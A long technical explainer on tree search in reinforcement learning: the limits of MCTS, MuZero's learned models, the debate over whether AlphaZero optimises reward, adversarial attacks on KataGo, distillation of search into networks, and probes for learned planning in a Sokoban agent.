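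In a version with twenty steps, the player can stop or go on at each step. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 0.95, stopping one step later gives 0.90, and the reward keeps falling to 0 at the last opportunity to stop. Going on all twenty times gives 1. Because the rewards get worse with each step until the end, the search keeps returning to the early exits. With an exploration constant of 4 and equal priors, the formula in the paper gives a minimum of 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, before the search first finds the reward of 1. (The paper prints an even larger number, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A search that checked every branch would need about a million steps.

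This is a worst case. The proof assumes that the search has no learned value, and a program that remembered which branches it had finished could avoid the trap. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), pointed out that such results don't explain why UCT works in Go with the limited number of simulations possible during a game. But the example does show that we can infer very little about a search of realistic length from a correct model and a proof of convergence.

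### When more search does not help

The benefit of extra search depends heavily on the task. In Go, MuZero kept improving when given up to 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Across 57 Atari games, its performance rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. It also played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

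Hamrick and colleagues found that search helped MuZero mostly during training. They also tested the trained agents with 625 simulations per move, compared with 10 to 50 in training, and the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number of simulations. This test did not include small-board Go.

An inaccurate model could explain the decline, because errors accumulate as the search looks further ahead. But when the learned model was replaced with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, the median gain was still only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, with more than double the score at 625 simulations, but the simulator also revealed information a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

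Another test revealed a different source of error. In Sokoban the agent has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest learned value. Even with the perfect simulator, this did much worse than following the policy network without search. The likely reason is that the value network was unreliable for actions the policy rarely took. Breadth-first search tries those actions as often as the others and can pick one because the network overestimates its value. In Monte Carlo tree search, the prior steers most simulations away from such actions.

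The same study trained agents on a few mazes of Minipacman, a simplified version of the arcade game, and tested them on mazes of a different type. With the learned model, search raised scores slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, but scores still fell at 3,125 simulations and stayed far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. Planning could make up for only a small part of what the networks had not learned.

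*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts reward. The researchers trained dozens of agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They listed every possible sequence of four or eight actions from a given state and compared the total reward the model predicted for each with the real total. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. Errors grew with the length of the prediction even for the agent's own behaviour. In the pole and landing tasks, the model from early in training was also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, which limits how far planning can improve a policy.

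To see how this affected search, they removed the value network and estimated values by random playouts inside the model instead. When they also replaced the prior with equal probabilities, search with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. With the prior restored, search improved on the policy network in the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than search with the true rules, and gave no improvement in Breakout. The complete MuZero, with its value network, did substantially better than its policy network alone throughout training. The prior therefore saves time and keeps the search among actions for which the model is reasonably accurate, but it also makes the search less likely to discover a good plan that differs greatly from what the agent usually does.

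Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that search can do harm even when the model is accurate, so improving the model may not be enough. They first calculated the odds of finding a plan when only one of ten actions leads forward at each step and any other makes reward impossible. A thousand random three-step sequences have a 63% chance of including the right one, but for a thousand ten-step sequences the chance is about one in ten million. A perfect model doesn't help, because the search almost never samples the plan that works. Picking each action by an accurate value function would solve the problem without search.

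The main experiments used simulated robots and two similar agents. TD-MPC2 normally searches before it acts, though not with Monte Carlo tree search. MR.Q also learns a model, but uses it only to form a better internal description of the situation. TD-MPC2 draws three-step action sequences, some at random and some from the policy network, and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the learned value of the final state. It repeats this with new candidates guided by the best ones, then carries out the first action of a high-scoring sequence.

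The researchers added this search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. On Acrobot, the task with the two-jointed arm, MR.Q's model had about a quarter as much error as TD-MPC2's, and its predictions of total reward were more accurate. But search lowered MR.Q's score by 107 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 121, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. It lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks in this comparison.

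Chang and colleagues traced the harm to *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data that a network learned from and the cases it has to judge. Both agents train their value function towards

Q(s,a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action that the policy network would take there. Without search, the agent really takes such actions, apart from some random exploration, and if their values are too high, disappointing results correct them. With search, the agent often does something else. The training target still relies on the value of π(s′), but the agent seldom tries that action and finds out what it is worth. The policy network makes this worse, because it learns to choose actions with high estimated values, including those whose values are too high. The errors then spread to earlier states through the training target, and the search selects plans that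 end where the value function is too optimistic.

The measurements fit this account. Adding search to MR.Q made its value estimates too high in nearly every task, and search helped only in the task with the least overestimation. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also tested a remedy. They trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, both in training and when scoring plans. An action then gets a high value only if all ten estimates are high.

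| Group of tasks | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | Search with the lowest of ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The final column includes a few smaller changes to the agent, but the number of value functions clearly mattered. With two instead of ten, the score fell by 0.63 on the Gym tasks and by 0.40 on the humanoid tasks with hands. On the DeepMind Control Suite, the improved search still did slightly worse than no search. On the humanoid tasks with hands, even the unmodified search helped.

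AlphaZero is less prone to this mismatch because it trains its value network on the results of games in which search chose the moves. MuZero also learns its values from play guided by search, but the Sokoban test shows that a similar problem can arise when its search gives weight to actions the agent rarely takes.

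## Whether AlphaZero optimises reward

AlphaZero scores possible continuations of the game before every move, but most of that score comes from a neural network that learned to predict results. Alex Turner and the independent writer Gwern Branwen have argued online about whether such a program optimises reward, which here means the result of a finished game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The argument grew out of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which analyses only model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern mocked it for treating AlphaZero as an annoying exception, as if no capable agent would plan or search. Turner replied that the essay's analysis was limited to model-free methods but its lesson was not. He had already suggested in the essay that its main points would apply to agents that use models, although the method might affect which values they acquire.

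### An evaluator that may have learned something else

Turner agrees that some planners optimise reward, such as the idealised agent AIXI and a tree search that scores its leaves with the reward itself. Gwern quoted Turner's earlier remark that certain algorithms "do optimize the reward" and took it to cover every model-based method. Turner answered that he had meant two algorithms that searched on reward directly and were very unlike AlphaZero.

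AlphaZero's search relies mostly on its value network. By Turner's general argument about training, that network may have learned to track anything that correlated with reward. Turner's examples are winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger". The whole program then optimises for whatever the network tracks. Turner judges whether reward is the target by where most of the "optimization power" comes from, and would accept that it was if most of that power came from search on the reward signal.

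### The evaluator as a cache

Gwern replied that tree search converges, meaning that with enough simulations, true results outweigh all of the value network's mistakes. If the network overrates captures, for example, a deeper search finds positions in which a capture leads to a loss, and the capture's average value falls. The network's estimates originally came from those same results. Gwern therefore described the network as a cache, a store of answers that saves a program from working them out again, and thought it absurd to say that a function computes something different once it has a cache.

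The comparison to a cache is only partly right. Deleting an ordinary cache slows a program but doesn't change its answers. AlphaZero's value network evaluates positions that no search has examined, and deleting it would change many of the program's moves. According to *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero, the policy learns to match the search's visit counts, while the value learns to predict the final result of the game. The phrase "cache of the search" therefore describes the policy better than the value.

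Convergence also doesn't guarantee good decisions after a practical amount of search. The example from Orseau and Munos shows that the limit can take impractically long to reach, and decisions need not improve steadily before then. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied artificial two-player games in which more search leads to worse decisions. They proved that this happens, even with a perfect evaluator, when every mistake is fatal and the exploration constant is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for N simulations. The search then spreads its visits so widely that it averages good and bad replies together, and deep in the tree the share of wins is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one. For 100 simulations, the constant must be at least about 330, far above the values game programs use, but their experiments suggest that the problem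 also arises in other games of this family.

### Winning by half a point

As evidence, Gwern notes that in actual play, Go and chess programs with tree search give up territory or pieces when ahead, if this makes the win safer, and take big risks when behind. A program that valued territory for its own sake would not do this. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explained that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of the win (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

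If one move wins by half a point with 99% probability and another wins by twenty points with 95% probability, their expected rewards are 0.98 and 0.90. If AlphaGo maximises reward, it should choose the narrow win, and the play that Gwern described fits this well. That play counts heavily against the idea that these programs pursue captures or territory. But the value network also learned only from wins and losses, so a program that maximised the network's estimate would play the same way, and the evidence doesn't show whether AlphaGo maximises reward or a good prediction of it.

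Steven Byrnes, a researcher who has written about the motivation of brain-like AI, proposed a description between the two positions. A planner usually evaluates possible futures with its learned value function, not the source of the reward. It therefore plans towards a high learned value, whatever that value has come to track. In AlphaZero, the learned value and the reward differ except where the search reaches the end of the game.

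A program by Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, shows how much depends on the score inside the search. They wanted to cure the careless endgame moves of programs like AlphaGo, which they traced to the win-or-lose reward. SAI's network estimates the current player's lead in points and a number β for how certain that lead is. The estimated chance of winning with x bonus points is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (lead + x)))

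With β = 1, a lead of 20 points and a lead of 10 both give a chance of winning above 99.99%, so a search that maximises this chance hardly distinguishes a good move from one that loses 10 points. In its greediest setting, SAI subtracts the present lead before it evaluates later positions. For a player 20 points ahead, keeping the lead then scores 0.5 and losing half of it scores about 0.00005. The search therefore favours moves that preserve or increase the lead, although the network was trained only on wins and losses, not on winning margins. The same network can produce cautious or greedy play, depending on the formula that the search maximises.

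### Reversing the score

A thought experiment separates reward from the value network more sharply. Suppose engineers reverse the scoring of finished chess games, so that checkmating the opponent earns −1 and being checkmated earns +1, but leave AlphaZero's trained networks unchanged. Winning and reward, which always coincided in training, now conflict.

| Position | Scores in the search after the reversal | AlphaZero's choice |
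|---|---|---|
| One move gives checkmate, the only other gives stalemate (a draw) | −1 and 0 | Stalemate |
| One move gives checkmate, another keeps an extra queen | −1 and about +0.95 | Keep the queen |
| The opening, with no finished game within reach | The network's old estimates | The same move as before |

When both moves end the game, only the new reward determines the choice, and AlphaZero avoids the winning move. In the opening, AlphaZero relies entirely on the network and plays for a win, even though it would now lose a point for winning. Between these cases, the search gives checkmate a low value, but the network still gives a high value to being a queen ahead. AlphaZero would therefore build up a winning position and then avoid checkmating its opponent. An agent that pursued the new reward throughout would give away its queen and try to get its own king checkmated.

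Between these cases, the choice depends on how many simulations reach a finished game. Suppose the network values the positions after move A at +0.8 and those after move B at −0.8. If a fraction f of the simulations after each move reach the end of the game, where A's lines win and B's lose, A's average after the reversal is

0.8 × (1 − f) − f

and B's is the same number with the opposite sign. A stays ahead until f reaches 4/9, or about 44%. (A real search would not keep f equal for both moves, because it shifts its visits towards the better average.) More simulations raise f, which is the truth in Gwern's argument. With unlimited search, AlphaZero would play for the new reward from the first move. With the usual 800 simulations per move, f in the opening is close to zero.

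After the reversal, AlphaZero chooses reward over winning near the end of the game but still plays to win earlier on, so it doesn't pursue reward reliably enough to count as a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. MuZero's search never uses true results, so it would not react to the reversal even one move from checkmate.

Further training would change this. Each finished game would train the value network to predict the reversed result from that game's positions. The adjustment might be indirect, because both sides in self-play would now avoid giving checkmate. Many early games would probably end in draws, and the network would first learn that an extra queen is worth about 0. The random moves in self-play would still produce some checkmates, from which it could learn that the extra queen is a liability. Eventually the program would probably play to lose. Gwern described this as the dog wagging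 the tail sooner or later. However, this correction happens only if training continues and includes the positions where the network is wrong. If the weights are fixed, only the program's search can correct the network's errors.

### How far search corrected KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attack shows how a strong Go program behaves when its evaluator is badly wrong, without the need to reverse a score. KataGo learns by self-play and searches in the style of AlphaZero, although it also gives secondary weight to the points margin, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

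The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to the network's weights. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

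KataGo lost all 1,000 games it played without search. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation), KataGo is much stronger than any human, but it still lost 97.3% of its games. With 10 million visits per move, nearly 2,500 times as many, it lost 72%. That much search takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. KataGo probably kept losing because, as in the worked tree with two moves, the capture usually lies too deep for the search to reach.

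Humans can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Gwern doubted that these attacks matter to the argument, because model-free players tend to be even more vulnerable. Search did help KataGo, which did worst without it. But Gwern's claim about AlphaZero also requires search to correct the evaluator well enough for reward to determine the moves, and it usually failed to do so against this attack.

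KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost all 50 of its games against a new network with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was at fault. New adversaries beat all of them:

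| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
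| After nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

In the rows for the nine-round defence, the benefit of search varies greatly between attacks. Eight times as many visits nearly eliminated one attack, while another still won 42% of games at a much higher visit count. Both attacks used rings, and humans find them about equally easy to stop. A different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits and also won less often with more search.

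These results also limit how much Gwern can expect further training to help. Each defence worked against the attacks used in its training, but the networks failed again against variations of those attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that meets only opponents like itself may seldom see the positions it misjudges.

KataGo's losses don't prove that it has a goal other than winning, since a player can try to win and misjudge the board. But the mechanism is the same as in the reversed chess program. In both, the search heads for positions that the network rates highly but that lead to low reward. The chess program looks as if it has a different goal only because its network is wrong in a consistent direction.

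### What the two sides still disagree about

This part of the dispute is about the word "optimise". Turner and Gwern could agree on every move the program would make in the reversed chess game and still describe the program differently. Gwern calls reward the target because more search and more training would both move the program towards it. Turner asks which number decides the moves the program makes now. Neither disputes that AlphaZero was optimised by reward.

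Turner's phrase "most of the optimization power" refers to something measurable. Researchers could reverse the scoring in an open-source chess program and record how many simulations it takes to change the program's choice of move in positions at different distances from the end of the game. This would produce a curve rather than a yes-or-no answer. The KataGo experiments already provide some points on such a curve for ordinary evaluator errors, and the number of simulations needed varies greatly from one error to another.

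The disagreement is more substantive for planners outside board games. AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to determine who won any finished game it simulates. Byrnes gave the contrasting example of an AI considering whether to invent a new kind of microscope from a half-formed idea. A learned value function could score such a vague plan, but it is hard to see how an external reward function could. Byrnes also expects such an AI to face a changing world with far too many options to try, some of them irreversible, so its value function might never converge on the reward. If so, reward would influence its plans much less than it influences AlphaZero's, and errors in the learned values would matter more.

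## How search is distilled into a network, and what is lost

AlphaZero runs hundreds of simulations to choose each move, and its network is trained to give much the same answer immediately. Training a network to reproduce the choices of a slower search is called *distillation*. The trained network can play well with little or no search, and its results against the full program show how much of the search it has learned.

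### The training loop

AlphaZero plays games against itself and searches before every move. For each position it stores the visit counts from the search and, once the game is over, the result z. It converts the counts into a probability for each move:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all legal moves b. When τ, the temperature, is 1, π(a) is the move's share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, the most-visited move gets all the probability. Training then changes the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

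l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of v, the network's prediction of the result. The second is smallest when the network's own move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The last term keeps the weights small, which helps to prevent overfitting. (Its constant c is not the one in the search formula.)

In the two-move tree described earlier, the network began with probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. After 100 simulations, the search had visited A 7 times and B 93 times, so the training target is 0.07 for A and 0.93 for B. If the network learns these probabilities exactly and its value estimates stay the same, the next search of this position starts with B and doesn't try A until the 42nd simulation, whereas the original search tried A in its first three simulations. The visits that no longer go to A go deeper into the line after B,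 where they may find something new. Anything new changes the next training target, and the process repeats.

Silver and colleagues call search a "policy improvement operator" because its probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network's own. AlphaGo Zero's first training run generated 4.9 million self-play games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. Training stalls if the search's probabilities stop differing from the network's. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that searches that use little compute and mostly repeat the network's first choice can produce many positions but little for the policy to learn.

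Reward affects the policy less directly in AlphaZero than in REINFORCE, where it multiplies the policy update. In AlphaZero, the result of the game trains the value prediction, the value prediction guides the search, and the policy learns to match the search's move probabilities. If the value prediction overrates some kind of position and the search fails to correct it, the policy learns to favour moves that lead to such positions.

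### What the visit counts approximate

Copying visit counts may look like an arbitrary choice, since the search also computes an average value for each move. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the counts approximate the solution of a well-defined problem. The problem is to find the move probabilities y that maximise

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ × KL(p, y)

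Here q(a) is the search's average value for move a, so the first part is the value to expect from choosing moves with probabilities y. KL(p, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/y(a)), which measures how far y has moved from the network's original probabilities p. It grows without limit if y abandons a move that the network considered possible. The weight of this penalty is

λ = c√N / (number of legal moves + N)

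where N is the number of simulations and c is the exploration constant. The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on its own values and less on the network's first impression. The exact solution is

y(a) = λ p(a) / (α − q(a))

with α set so that the probabilities sum to 1.

After ten simulations of the two-move tree, the averages are −0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, and λ is 0.26. The exact solution gives A 30% and B 70%, while the visits are split 40% to 60%. The visit counts lag because the search had visited A three times by the time it found the loss. After 100 simulations, the exact solution is 8% and 92%, and the visits are 7% and 93%. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution as the one that makes the selection scores of all moves equal. After 100 simulations, A and B both score about 0.33.

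If the values stayed fixed during the search, the error for any move would be at most (number of legal moves − 1) / (number of legal moves + number of simulations). With 35 legal moves and 800 simulations, that is about 4 percentage points.

The difference matters when the search runs few simulations. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit counts in MuZero with the exact solution and tested both versions on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions. With five simulations per move, the exact version did far better, mainly because it gave the network better targets. Five visits can't cover most of the actions, and visit shares can only change in steps of a fifth. With about 24 or more simulations, the two versions performed similarly.

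The result means that AlphaZero resembles policy-gradient methods that limit how far each update can move the policy. AlphaZero's loop raises expected value while keeping the policy near its earlier version, much as GRPO's penalty keeps a language model near a reference copy. But the expected value is calculated from q, the search's estimate, and most of that estimate comes from the network when few simulations reach the end of a game.

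### The strength of the network alone

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player whose opponent is rated d points higher should expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Each program took part with 400 simulations per move, with its policy network alone and with its value network alone. The last column applies the formula to their ratings.

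| Player | Tournament Elo | Expected score against the same program with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 0.02 |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | 1992 | 0.06 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 0.04 |
| Leela, value network alone | 2418 | 0.07 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | |

Without search, AlphaZero's policy network is 693 Elo points behind the full program, so it should score about 2 points in 100 games against it. Leela's policy network, also without search, is only 178 Elo points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations. A better network can make up for much of the search that a weaker one needs, although it would still lose easily to the same network with search.

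The policy network alone evaluates the position once and plays the most probable move. The value network alone evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best move, so it still compares alternatives one move ahead. Even this small comparison adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela.

The gap is far larger in Go. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's raw network at 3,055 and the full program, with five seconds per move, at 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000, which is too rare to check by playing. But the network without search was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier, which searched on 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144.

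### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also tried to distil a search into a network directly, without self-play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. The resulting 15.3 billion examples would have taken one copy of Stockfish nearly 9,000 days. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. Like the value-table robot, it compares learned values without working out what happens next.

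In fast (blitz) games against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level there. Memorisation can't explain this, because new games soon reach positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs on Lichess, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, that programs keep playing lost games where people resign, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because none has played at classical time controls.

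The transformer also had Stockfish's help in finishing won games. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five. With no memory of its previous moves, the network could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers played the move Stockfish chose. The network's input also left out earlier positions, so it couldn't predict a draw by repetition.

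Better labels and inputs might fix these problems, but they probably wouldn't close the whole gap. In the tournament the transformer was 412 Elo points behind its teacher, Stockfish, which gives an expected score of 0.09 per game. It solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles, compared with Stockfish's 99.8%. Larger models and more data helped, but in tests at a fixed model size, performance stopped improving beyond about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that perfect distillation is still out of reach, and that closing the gap might take a new kind of network rather than a bigger one.

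Later networks have narrowed the gap. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a policy network whose design takes better account of how chess pieces move. This let it reach a rating of 2347 with a thirtieth of the 270-million-parameter transformer's computation per move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with an improved design, trained on Leela's self-play games, in which a search of 600 positions chose each move. The new network reached 2374 when it played its most probable move and 2466 when it compared the values of all legal moves. These tournaments also rated the 270-million-parameter transformer at 2299, so the scales are roughly comparable, and 2466 is about level with AlphaZero using 400 simulations. Leela's full engine, which uses search, also became more than 100 points stronger with the new network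 than with an older one of similar size.

Miłosz and colleagues gave two reasons why imitating search is a poor way to train a network that will play without it. Visit counts are only a rough guide to which move gives such a network the best chance of winning. The training games also came from a player with search, while the network alone makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. The team trained Chessformer further by having it play itself without search and rewarding wins, but the best version gained only about 17 points.

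Before the further training, the network found 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 77% of those in four and 58% of those in five. Afterwards it found about 81% of the checkmates in four. Training on puzzles alone raised the network's puzzle score from 93.9% to 96.8%, but made it 258 Elo points weaker in games. Puzzle accuracy is therefore an unreliable measure of how much of the search a network has learned.

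The policy can also fail to learn an answer that the search clearly provides. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzle positions in which a Leela network favoured the winning move at an intermediate layer but played a different move. The search that supplies its training targets would put almost all the probability on the winning move. In 97% of these positions, the network's value output also rated the result of the winning move higher. The network failed even though it does some look-ahead internally, as Jenner and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Many of the missed moves were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Training reduces the average error over all positions, and a preference for safe moves that suits most positions can override the right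 answer in rare ones.

### Paying in training instead of in search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and tested agents on a 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Agents trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. This trade-off held down to a search of one position, where the agent relies on the network alone.

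Jones had considered computation during play much "cheaper" than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, whereas training has to improve the network across all the positions that might arise.

Whether the extra training reduces total compute depends on how many moves the agent will play. If the original training uses as much compute as a million searched moves, ten times as much training uses the equivalent of nine million more. It saves 14/15 of the compute for each later move, so it makes up for the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. A widely used system could easily play more than that.

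In Hex, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength also rises with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. If the Hex rate held for AlphaGo Zero's raw network, it would need roughly 18,000 times as much training to make up the 2,130 points it loses without search. The exact rate may not carry over to harder games, however, because the Hex agents could reach perfect play within hours on one graphics card.

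### What changes when the search is gone

The obvious benefit of distillation is speed. In a card game studied in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), a trained policy took 0.0003 seconds per move, while a small tree search took one to two seconds. The trained agents also won 66 to 69% of their games against this search, which had to guess the hidden cards. A fast policy can be stronger than a slower search, but these agents had not learned by copying the search they beat.

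Developers can keep some of the search. *AlphaDefect* (2026), on an agent for the card game Slay the Spire 2, reports a gain of a few points from searching only in certain fights, and only when the network gives its top move a probability below 0.9. This saves time but leaves the network's confident mistakes uncorrected.

Without search, a policy network that always plays its most probable move makes the same choice every time it is in the same position, so such mistakes stay until someone retrains it. Even retraining may not fix them. Miłosz and colleagues found that self-play mostly recovered winning moves that the network already ranked second or third, and recovered none that it gave a probability below about 0.05. As with REINFORCE, a move that the policy almost never tries has almost no chance of being rewarded.

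Distillation also removes the part of the system where someone could supply a new goal. Suppose the rules of the two-move game change so that the line after A ends in a win worth +1. A search that uses the retrained network and the new rules first tries A on simulation 42 and finds the win on simulation 44. By simulation 83, it has visited A more often than B and would play A. The policy network alone still gives A a probability of 0.07 and plays B. Its weights record which move the search preferred, but not that the search avoided A because of a loss three positions later. A network could take the goal as an extra input, but it would have to learn in training how to act on each kind of goal.

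Developers can reverse the loss of flexibility if they still have a model of the environment and a way to score outcomes. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) notes that AlphaZero's search can in principle use any policy and value networks trained for the same environment, including those from PPO. A network that doesn't plan when its developers test it can therefore become part of a planner later, and the planner may choose moves that the network alone would almost never play.

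## Planning inside networks trained without a planner

A network can plan without a separate search algorithm if training has built something like a search into its weights. This *learned planning* is hard to detect from behaviour alone, so researchers have looked for plans in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

Deciding whether a model-free agent plans requires a definition of planning that doesn't assume a separate model of the environment, because the agent has none. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent can make these predictions in any way. A network that merely contains a forecast of its own behaviour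 doesn't meet this definition.

### A network that plays Sokoban

Bush and colleagues studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Their agent is a recurrent network whose design Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its activations over to the next move. Bush and colleagues trained it by model-free reinforcement learning for 250 million transitions (single steps of play).

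Agents of this design behave as if they plan. They do better than MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels if they get time to think before moving. But a large collection of learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour, so the researchers looked for a plan inside the network. They guessed that the network would store it square by square, since each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both.

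They looked for the answers with *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations while the network itself is left unchanged. The probe multiplied the 32 numbers at a square by a separate set of weights for each of the five answers (up, down, left, right and never) and picked the answer with the highest total. A probe with only 160 weights can't compute much itself, but some future moves may be obvious from the board, so the researchers also trained probes on the raw board for comparison. The probes on the activations did far better in all three layers. Giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly improved them, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

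When the probes' predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, a detour replaced a direct but blocked route, or a box was reassigned to a different target. This resembles bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet, except that the network extends many routes in parallel. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, the decoded plan became more accurate over the 15 extra passes through the network.

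A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although counting in twos takes no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes "planning-compatible" representations, which a probe can find, from places in the network where changing the activations changes the output.

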